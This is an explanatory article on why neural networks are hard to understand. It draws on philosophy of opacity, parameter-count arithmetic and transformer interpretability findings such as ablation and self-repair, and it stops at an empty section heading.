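# Why neural networks are hard to understand, for their users and for experts

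## What it means for a neural network to be opaque

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another through a great many small calculations. Networks sort photographs, estimate patients' risk of disease and produce the replies of chatbots. A computer file stores every number that a network uses, so anyone with the file can look at them all. Yet even the people who made the network usually cannot explain why it gives the outputs it does. Philosophers and computer scientists call a system opaque to a person if that person cannot follow its workings even with full access to them.

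### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the input, each later layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and the output layer produces the answer.

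The weights and biases are the network's parameters. After training, they stay the same for every input, whereas the activations are computed anew each time. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of neurons and layers and the connections between them. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes an architecture as a set of possible functions, from which the parameter values pick out one.

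A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, and the network outputs a score for every token that could come next.

### A network worked by hand

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook on deep learning (2016), works through a network small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR.

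A single weighted sum of the inputs cannot do the job. When x1 is off, the output has to rise as x2 comes on; when x1 is on, it has to fall. A weighted sum gives x2 one fixed weight, so it cannot do both, and the best-fitting sum returns 0.5 in all four cases. Two neurons between input and output solve the problem:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
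|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(1) = 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

The network has nine parameters: four weights of 1 leading into h1 and h2, their biases of 0 and −1, the output weights 1 and −2, and an output bias of 0. Anyone who can add can follow every step. The neurons also have plain meanings. The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is active only when both inputs are on. The output is the number of inputs that are on, minus 2 if both are.

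### Why training leaves no design document

The textbook's nine numbers could be written by hand because the problem was already understood. Nobody knows which numbers would let a network recognise a face or continue a paragraph, so engineers use training to find them. Training starts from small random parameters. A program runs the network on an example with a known right answer and measures the error with a formula called the loss. It then works out whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, over many examples.

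Suppose we fix eight of the nine numbers above and start the ninth, the weight from h2 to the output, at −1.5 instead of −2. On the input (1, 1), the network returns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The right answer is 0, so the squared error is 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, and subtracting one tenth of the slope moves the weight to −1.6. The output falls to 0.4 and the error to 0.16. More steps bring the weight as close to −2 as we like. Nothing in the procedure refers to counting or to both inputs being on. The weight ends up near −2 because that value makes the error small, but the file doesn't record that reason.

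A network with more layers has more parts that nobody specified. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the training examples fix only what the output layer must produce. The layers between the input and the output are called "hidden layers" because the data contain no target for them. They add that gradient descent would usually not arrive at whole numbers as clean as the ones above. One reason is that if you multiply the weights into h1 by 0.73 and divide the weight from h1 to the output by 0.73, the network returns exactly the same output for every input. Infinitely many such settings fit the data equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the random numbers it started from.

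A programmer who writes ordinary software, such as a tax calculator, has a procedure in mind, and the variable names, comments and specification record it, if imperfectly. The philosopher Kathleen Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it (Creel, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020)). People write and document the learning algorithm, but nobody writes the one that results. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, presented its paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, it said that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron does simple arithmetic, but do not know why that arithmetic results in the behaviour they see.

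A complete record of a neural network's training would not necessarily make the network understandable. Stein and Raidl distinguish prediction opacity, which concerns what a finished network has encoded, from learning opacity, which concerns how its weights came to be what they are. Designers can log every update and still not understand how the learning unfolded. Stein and Raidl attribute this to three properties that networks in training share with complex systems in nature: small differences in the starting weights can grow large, each update feeds into the next, and everything depends on the particular training data. They suspect that some of this opacity is permanent, because a procedure without those properties would no longer learn the way networks do. Their argument is conceptual and relies on analogy rather than measurement, but it does explain why having access to the training run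 is different from having a design document.

### Opaque to whom, and when

Definitions of opacity usually start with the work of Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who was writing about computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly, everything about the process that bears on knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if their nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

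So opacity is a relation between a network and a person, and it can change. The XOR network is opaque to someone who doesn't know what a ReLU is, but they can learn enough in ten minutes to understand it. A network may also be opaque to a patient and much less so to the engineer who trained it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical study of astrophysical models, calls this kind of opacity perspectival.

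Whether a neural network is opaque depends on what counts as "relevant". If only the weights and the arithmetic matter, anyone with the file and unlimited time can know everything relevant about the network, and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, grants that in a sense such networks "are not opaque at all". Humphreys later introduced a separate term for deep networks, "representational opacity". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) uses the term and concludes that nobody can tell how the model represents or accounts for the thing it makes predictions about. On this view, the missing element is the meaning of the numbers, which can't be learned from a printout of them.

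Creel disputes another part of Humphreys's account. Humphreys wrote that simulations run too fast, and are too complex, for any person or group to reproduce. Creel answers that speed does not matter, because people can read the log of a fast computation afterwards at their own pace. Length is a real obstacle, because checking the log could take longer than a human life. Even a reader who finished would still have to work out how all the steps together produce the result.

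Opacity also has different causes. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), which most discussions of the subject cite, distinguishes three. An owner may keep a system secret to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The person affected may lack the technical education to read it. Or the way machine learning works, by mathematical optimisation over huge numbers of examples and properties, may not match the scale and style of human reasoning. *What's happening inside the black box* (2016), a commentary on Burrell's paper, labels these intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity, and observes that they call for different remedies. Changes in the law can end secrecy and better schooling can reduce illiteracy, but neither removes the mismatch with human reasoning. Schooling also helps less with neural networks than with other software, because the code that runs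 a network is fairly short and the network's behaviour depends on its parameters.

Several companies publish the full weights of their language models, which removes most of the secrecy around those models. Illiteracy and mismatch remain, and the discussion below covers both.

### What understanding a network can mean

People may mean different things when they say that they understand a network, or that nobody does. The most literal kind of understanding is being able to step through the computation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, carry out every calculation behind a prediction. Lipton doesn't specify a reasonable time, but remarks that human capacities are so limited that it can vary only by several orders of magnitude. Simulatability therefore depends more on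 size than on the type of model. A linear formula with a vast number of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A person can easily work through the XOR network by hand, but current language models, with billions of parameters or more, are far too large for that.

Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree, for example, might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". In the XOR network, h1 counts the inputs that are 1, and h2 detects when both are 1. Lipton warns against accepting such interpretations too easily, even in simple models. The weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also receives the patient's age or immune status, so an interpretation that looks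 obvious can depend on which other inputs the model happens to include.

A person may also want to know which algorithm the network carries out. Creel calls knowing this functional transparency. She distinguishes it from structural transparency, which is knowing how the code implements the algorithm, and run transparency, which is knowing what happened on one occasion with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Creel holds that each kind of transparency can occur without the others. Someone with the weights and an image could trace the responses of thousands of neurons to the network's classification and still not know why it classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

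*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, separates these achievements less sharply, treating a model that a person can simulate as one that is also decomposable. The XOR example casts some doubt on this, because the same arithmetic can be read in two ways. The expression h1 − 2 × h2 can be read as "count, then subtract two if both are on". But it also equals (h1 − h2) − h2, and h1 − h2 is 1 whenever at least one input is on, so it can be read equally well as "at least one, but not both".

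The difficulty is much greater in a slightly larger network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR perfectly. They tested every circuit in it, meaning every connected sub-network running from input to output, to see which could compute XOR alone. They then listed every consistent way of reading the neurons in each successful circuit as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each. A person could step through this network with a pencil in minutes, but these tests would give them no basis for saying which algorithm it runs. This supports Creel's separation. How much it matters is less clear, because Méloux and colleagues allow that one might give up the demand for a single correct explanation and accept any that predicts the network's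 behaviour and shows how to change it.

Explaining one output is a more modest aim. A fair explanation of why the XOR network returned 0 for (1, 1) is that both inputs were on, and anyone can check this by switching either input off, which changes the output to 1. It is harder to say how much x1 contributed. Switching x1 on raises the output by 1 if x2 is off but lowers it by 1 if x2 is on, so even for this network, a single score for x1 depends on which comparison is chosen. Lipton classes explanations of single outputs as post-hoc interpretability. A verbal reason, a picture that highlights the important regions of an image, or a similar earlier case can be informative without describing the mechanism. Lipton notes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way, although nobody can read the workings of their brains.

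Finally, prediction means knowing in advance what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried. The rule "exactly one input is on" predicts the XOR network perfectly on the four intended inputs, which were its training data, but is misleading outside them. Given one half and one half, the network returns 1, as if one input were on. Given 2 and 0, it returns 0. For inputs that are not negative, the output depends only on their sum, rising to 1 when the sum is 1 and then falling at the same rate. A person can also predict a system well with no idea how it works, as someone who has used the same spam filter for years may. Stepping through the calculation shows how the network works, but gives the answer only once the whole calculation is done.

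### Lay users, practitioners and interpretability researchers

Creel lists three groups who want transparency: the scientists who use computational systems, the modellers and computer scientists who create them, and the citizens they affect. For neural networks, it is useful to group people a little differently, by what they know about machine learning and what they do with it.

Lay users have no training in machine learning but use a network or are affected by its decisions. They include loan applicants and doctors who consult a diagnostic program, even doctors who are experts in medicine. Creel reports that the lack of an explanation is one of the reasons cited for doctors' reluctance to trust such programs, even ones that reduce errors. Lay users face both illiteracy and mismatch. They mostly need an explanation of one output, and Lipton argues that such an explanation is useful only if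 it gives reasons that could turn out to be false and offers some way to contest them.

Practitioners are the data scientists and engineers who build or deploy models but do not specialize in studying their internals. They can read the code and retrain the network, but they usually worry about how it will behave outside the test data. Lipton retells a case that shows why. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risks. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively and more of them had survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that had kept such patients alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals could not have exposed the problem, since the asthma patients in those records would have had the same extra care, so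 someone had to find out what the model had learned.

Interpretability researchers study how networks work inside. Many of them pursue mechanistic interpretability, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define as the attempt to explain trained networks by uncovering their underlying mechanisms. These researchers want to find the algorithm a network has learned. According to Méloux and colleagues, they assume that some algorithm simpler than the whole network accounts for a given behaviour, and that a small part of the network carries it out. Anthropic observes that they are in one respect better placed than neuroscientists, because they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try whatever input they like. They have the education and often the weights, but they still face the mismatch, and the most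 obvious part of it is how many numbers a network contains.

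## How the number of parameters rules out reading a network

The XOR network has nine parameters, while the networks behind chatbots have billions or trillions. For most designs, a short formula gives the approximate number.

### Where the numbers come from

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same design. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. The length of this list is the network's width, d. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from one token to another, and a block of neurons, which works on each token separately. Attention uses four grids of weights, each with d rows and d columns, which makes 4d² parameters. The block usually has 4d neurons. Each neuron needs d weights to read the list and another d to add its result back, so the block has 4d × 2d = 8d² parameters.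 If we leave out biases and other small terms, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues do in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the total is:

parameters ≈ 12 × number of layers × d²

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and a width of 768. Each layer has four attention grids of 768 by 768 numbers, which hold about 2.4 million parameters in total. The layer's 3,072 neurons add 4.7 million, for about 7.1 million parameters per layer and 85 million in all twelve. The network also stores a list of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and another for each of the 1,024 positions a token can have in a text. These lists, called embeddings, bring the total to about 124 million.

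Doubling the width of a network quadruples the number of parameters in its layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which is 8 times the layers and 16 times the width of GPT-2 small. Its layers should therefore have 8 × 16² = 2,048 times as many parameters, or about 174 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists 175 billion.

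### How long it would take to read them

A person reading one number a second, without sleep, would need about four years to read the parameters of GPT-2 small, or about 17 years at 40 hours a week. Eighty years of reading day and night would cover about 2.5 billion numbers. That is enough for any one of the four smallest of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper, but not for the fifth smallest, which has 2.7 billion parameters. A trillion parameters would take about 32,000 years.

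Working through the calculation would take longer than reading the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, not counting the embeddings. For GPT-2 small, that is about 170 million operations. A person doing one per second would need more than five years, and would still have to compute the scores for the possible next tokens. A reply of a hundred tokens would take over 500 years. Even this small model from 2019 does not meet Lipton's standard, which is that a person can carry out the calculation in reasonable time.

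Today's largest models are much bigger than GPT-3. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That is sixteen times as many as GPT-3, though only 104 billion of them are active, or used, for any one token. Other large models of 2026 also use only a small part of the network for each token. The figures below for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash come from Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*, and those for Trinity Large, by the American start-up Arcee AI, from Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026).

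| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Years to read all | Years to read the active ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (2019) | 124 million | all | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | all | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Trinity Large (2026) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 13,000 | 410 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (2026) | 552 billion | 16 billion | 17,000 | 510 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 89,000 | 3,300 |

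Reading only the active parameters would still take centuries, and the next token may use different ones. Raschka's *Blog and Notes* lists two more American open-weight models of similar size, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling at 975 billion parameters and Amazon's Ergo at 1.1 trillion.

Some companies publish a model's size but not its weights. Alibaba did this with Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, 71 billion of them active, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither the weights nor the parameter counts of their flagship models.

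A computer can search and summarise the numbers, so nobody has to read them one by one. David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that researchers can look at billions of signals in a network within minutes. Bau called this an "embarrassment of data" and said the challenge is to sift through it. The reading times therefore rule out only a person studying the file directly. Any other approach has to reduce the numbers to something a person can take in.

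### Nine numbers can be too many

People can take in very little at once. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked lay people to estimate apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York City with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression, which is far simpler than a neural network. It multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results and a constant. One version used two inputs, adding $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. The other also used the numbers of bedrooms and total rooms, the days on the market, the maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Counting the constant, the first version had three parameters and the second had nine, as many as the XOR network.

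In the first three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two versions and either showed them its coefficients or presented it as a black box that gave only predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight facts about each. On the ordinary apartments, the two versions made identical predictions when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so only the presentation differed between the groups. The researchers recruited 1,250, 750, 1,000 and 800 people in the United States for the four experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs.

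In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. The second repeated the first with prices scaled down to typical American levels. In both, people who could see the two-input model's coefficients guessed best, while people who could see the eight-input model's guessed worse than people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the two-input group would do best before running the experiments. They found the eight-input group's poor performance only in a later analysis, so it is weaker evidence, although it appeared in both experiments.

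Seeing the coefficients didn't help people notice the model's mistakes either. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which both versions overpriced because they added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this inflated price than people who saw a black box. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

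In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they heard about any model, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference to how well they corrected the model's mistakes. Making their own estimates first may have led them to look at the apartments more carefully. The fourth experiment tested this idea with the two-input model and two invented apartments, and warned half of the participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people again corrected the model less if they saw its coefficients, but with the warning, seeing them made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had overwhelmed people and kept them from noticing what was odd about the apartment.

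These participants earned between $1 and $2.50 for a short task. With a calculator, most of them could have worked out the eight-input model's predictions exactly. The experiments therefore measure how much people absorb in ordinary use, which is less than they could work out with effort. They also involved only one model and one subject, apartment prices. The few coefficients distracted lay participants trying to guess a price, but they helped the researchers see that the model overvalued bathrooms and design the invented apartments to exploit this. The researchers note that a black box would have made such analysis harder.

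### Size and description length

The size of a neural network does not fully explain why it is opaque, because some very large things are easy to use. A city's telephone directory might have a million entries, but since the names are in alphabetical order, anyone can find a number by opening the book in the middle, ruling out one half, and repeating this with the remaining pages about twenty times. The answer depends on only one entry. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, nearly all of the 124 million parameters take part in every prediction, and none of them has a label.

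A network can also have far more parameters than its task requires. Suppose we replace the neuron h1 in the XOR network with a million copies of itself, each with an output weight of one millionth instead of 1. We do the same with h2, giving each copy an output weight of minus two millionths. The new network has 8,000,001 parameters, which would take three months to read at one a second. It returns the same output as the original for every input, and the same formula, h1 − 2 × h2, describes both. We could also disguise the repetition by rescaling each copy by a different factor, as we did with 0.73 earlier, so that no two neurons had the same weights, but the procedure would be just as short. Training can produce something similar. Researchers found that a small transformer had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, using a compact trigonometric method.

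The length of the shortest description that answers a person's question is a better guide to how hard something is to understand than the parameter count. The parameter count sets only an upper limit on this length, because the full list of weights, together with the architecture, is a complete description, though of little use to a human reader. A far shorter description answers every question about the widened XOR network's outputs. No short description covers the whole telephone directory, because the numbers follow no rule, but one line is enough to answer a question about one person.

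The apartment experiments fit this view. On the ordinary apartments, three numbers were enough to reproduce the rounded predictions of both versions of the model. People who saw those three numbers guessed the predictions best and people who saw nine guessed them worst, although only the length of the description differed. But short descriptions can fail on unusual inputs, where people may need them most. The two versions gave different prices for the real apartment with two bathrooms, so anyone who used the three numbers to predict the eight-input model's price would have been wrong.

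A large language model as a whole is probably not like the widened XOR network, in which many redundant numbers hid a short procedure. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and measured how well they predicted the next token. When the models had enough data and trained for long enough, each doubling of the parameter count reduced the loss by about 5 percent. Redundant copies would have left the loss unchanged, so at least some of the added parameters improved the predictions. This evidence is indirect, because a larger network could also improve by learning a more general rule, which might be shorter to describe than the special cases it replaces.

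A full description of a language model is also likely to be long because the model can recall many facts that no rule generates, such as the capitals of countries and the translations of animal names. The description would have to include all of these facts, so it would fill many volumes even if every page were clear. The model is like a telephone directory in this respect, but training does not put the entries in an order that people can use to look them up.

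A particular behaviour may still have a short description, even in a model with trillions of parameters. We cannot tell from the parameter count alone whether it does, and researchers have tested separately whether larger networks are harder to explain in practice. To find such a description, they have to work out which parts of the network produce the behaviour, but a transformer can spread a single computation over many parts.

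## How the transformer architecture spreads one computation over many parts

A transformer repeats a few simple kinds of part in every layer. Each part takes only a line or two of arithmetic to describe, but the way the parts share their results makes the model hard to understand. Following one token through GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, shows how they do this.

### From a token to a prediction

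Suppose the text so far is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The network should continue with "Mary". We follow the last token, "to".

The network adds the token's embedding, a list of 768 numbers, to the embedding of its position. The sum is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the list that every layer reads and adds to. Each token has its own stream.

The attention heads come next. A head copies information from the streams of some tokens into the stream of another. If x_i is the stream of token i, the head computes:

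score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

A(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) ÷ sum of exp(score(i, k)) over every token k up to i

output for token i = W_O × sum over j of A(i, j) × (W_V x_j)

Here i is the token that receives information, and j is a token it might come from, either i itself or an earlier one. W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are grids of weights. W_Q turns the receiving token's stream into 64 numbers called a query, and W_K turns the other token's stream into 64 numbers called a key. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, so the score is high when the key matches the query. In practice the head also divides each score by a constant. The second line, known as softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If "Mary" scored 4, "John" 2 and three other tokens 0, "Mary" would get 84 percent of the weight, "John" 11 percent and the others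 about 1.5 percent each. W_V extracts 64 numbers from each token's stream, and the head averages these lists using the weights. W_O then turns the average back into 768 numbers, which the network adds to the stream of "to".

W_Q and W_K determine where a head reads, and W_V and W_O determine what it copies. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) stresses that these are separate operations, which researchers can study independently.

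After the heads, a layer of neurons works on each token separately:

output = W_out × g(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

W_in has a row of weights for each neuron, and b_in holds the biases. The nonlinear function g is a smooth relative of ReLU. W_out has a column for each neuron, which gives how much the neuron adds to each number in the stream per unit of activation, and b_out is a list of constants. The network adds this output to the stream too.

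The numbers in a stream can become large as the layers add to it, so each layer reads a rescaled copy. Many models use this formula:

norm(x) = G × x ÷ σ, where σ is the square root of the average of the squared numbers in x

G is a list of learned factors, one for each number. GPT-2 small uses an older version that first subtracts the average.

After the twelfth layer, the network normalises the stream of "to" once more and multiplies it by a last grid, W_U, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines how much more likely one token is than the other. If the logit of "Mary" is 2.57 higher than that of "John", "Mary" is about 13 times as likely.

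### Every part writes into the same stream

The final stream of "to" is the sum of 157 lists: the starting list, the outputs of 144 heads and the outputs of 12 neuron layers. Researchers can record each list separately, but later parts of the network receive only the running total.

The individual numbers in that total, such as the 300th, usually have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that we could rotate the whole stream, like turning the axes of a graph, without changing the model's behaviour, as long as we rotated every grid that reads from it or writes to it in the same way. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, 48 for every number in the stream, so different pieces of information also have to share space in the stream as overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

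Later parts can remove some of what earlier parts wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons clear space by writing the negative of what is already there. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that this happens routinely in many models. They ran seven families of open models on ordinary text and compared the lists that different layers added to the stream, using a measure that is 1 for lists pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones. In five families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or in agreement. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect.

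The researchers then changed the strength of one layer's output. The stronger they made it, the more the next layer opposed it, so the opposition is a response to that output. The next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible readings of a token and the next removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this idea directly. If they are right, a researcher who examines a single layer's output will find information that the next layer is about to remove.

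### Trillions of routes

Later parts use what earlier parts wrote, so information can take many routes from the input to the output. To count these routes, Elhage and colleagues study a simplified transformer with no neuron layers and no normalisation. Each head's attention weights stay fixed at the values they take on a particular text. Only multiplication and addition remain, so the calculation can be multiplied out like a product of brackets in school algebra.

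Take a network with two layers of two heads each, a and b in the first layer and c and d in the second. The first layer turns the stream x into x + a(x) + b(x). The second layer keeps this and adds what c and d make of it, so the result is:

x + a(x) + b(x) + c(x) + d(x) + c(a(x)) + c(b(x)) + d(a(x)) + d(b(x))

Each of these nine terms is a route. In each layer, a route either passes through one of the two heads or skips the layer, so two layers give 3 × 3 routes. With 12 heads per layer there are 13 options, and 12 such layers give 13^12 routes, or about 23 trillion. A person looking at one route per second would need about 740,000 years to see them all. Only 144 of the routes use a single head and 9,504 use two, while more than three quarters pass through 11 or 12.

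Most of these routes may contribute very little. When Elhage and colleagues measured them in a two-layer model, routes through two heads barely improved its predictions, though they expected such routes to matter more in larger models. But even a short route can hold a lot of information. In a one-layer model, the effect of one head is described by a table with a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens, or 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the algorithm of such a model is no longer mysterious but still contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

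In another respect, the count is too low, because the attention weights in a real network are not fixed. An early head can write to the stream and change where a later head reads. In one common pair of heads, the first marks each token with the token before it, and the second uses those marks to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. Each attention score multiplies two streams together, so a score in the twelfth layer expands into 13^11 × 13^11 terms, a 25-digit number.

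Neuron layers rule out even this kind of sum. In the XOR network, neuron h2 is active only when both inputs are on. Each route into h2 contributes nothing alone, but together they produce an activation of 1, which a sum of their separate contributions would miss. We could get a sum back by recording how strongly each neuron responded to one text and holding those responses fixed, but the sum would describe only that text, because changing a word can alter thousands of neurons. Neuron layers hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer's layers, and Elhage and colleagues say they had much less success with neuron layers than with attention.

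### What happens when a part is missing

Researchers often use ablation instead of tracing routes. They remove a part by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on unrelated text, and then see what the network can no longer do. If the prediction hardly changes, they may conclude that the part did not matter.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong. The researchers studied a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). For each layer, they measured how much its output directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Then they replaced that output with outputs from other prompts and measured how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less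 than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to fall by at least that much, since removing a layer can also break later ones that depend on it.

When the researchers removed one attention layer, later layers made up for part of the drop in the answer's logit. A later attention layer added more to that logit, and some late neuron layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the drop. The model did this even though it was trained without dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and that an earlier theory gave as the cause of this behavior.

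*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) looked for the same effect in single heads and on general text. It defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct contribution that does not disappear when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. The paper found self-repair in several families of models, but the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next, and removing a head sometimes even improved the prediction.

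Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in heads of the last layer, where no later head or neuron could have compensated. This happens because of normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the numbers in the stream smaller, so σ shrinks, and dividing by a smaller σ enlarges everything that remains. If the remaining parts give the correct token a logit of 15 and σ falls by 2 percent, the logit rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30 percent of self-repair.

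Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the sentence about Mary and John in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They removed three heads in GPT-2 small that help to write "Mary" into the output. The margin of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each alone, so tests on single heads would have missed almost half of the damage.

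Removing parts in combination would expose such backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search when some of the important heads are already known. They measure the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once with the known heads in place and once with them gone, and rank the remaining heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact network. They also proved that a completely inactive backup can look exactly like a useless part as long as nothing has been removed.

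Researchers disagree about whether backups are really inactive until they are needed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair is usually the effect of a counterweight, a part that was already opposing the signal and opposes it less as the signal weakens. They asked four chat models from different developers whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict, so computations are not always spread widely. They then turned these neurons' signal down in steps. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should do nothing at first and then become active, but 68 of the 81 later parts they tested changed roughly in a straight line as the signal weakened, and 52 of these were counterweights.

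Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Seven followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The other three did not follow it, so the rule may not cover every case. They also chose their 81 parts because the weights linked those parts to words for truth or falsehood, so the share of counterweights could differ elsewhere. In their tests, normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. Whichever estimate is right, removing a part completely tests only one strength of its signal, and trying several strengths reveals more.

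Self-repair also seems to vary with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) tested six models trained on the same data, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. They removed heads until the direct loss was 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters made up the entire loss and a little more, so a removal test would have suggested that those heads did nothing useful. In the model with 12 billion parameters, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. Removal tests were therefore more accurate in the larger model on this task. The researchers saw the same trend in a second family of models, but nobody yet knows whether it holds for other tasks.

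### What newer designs add

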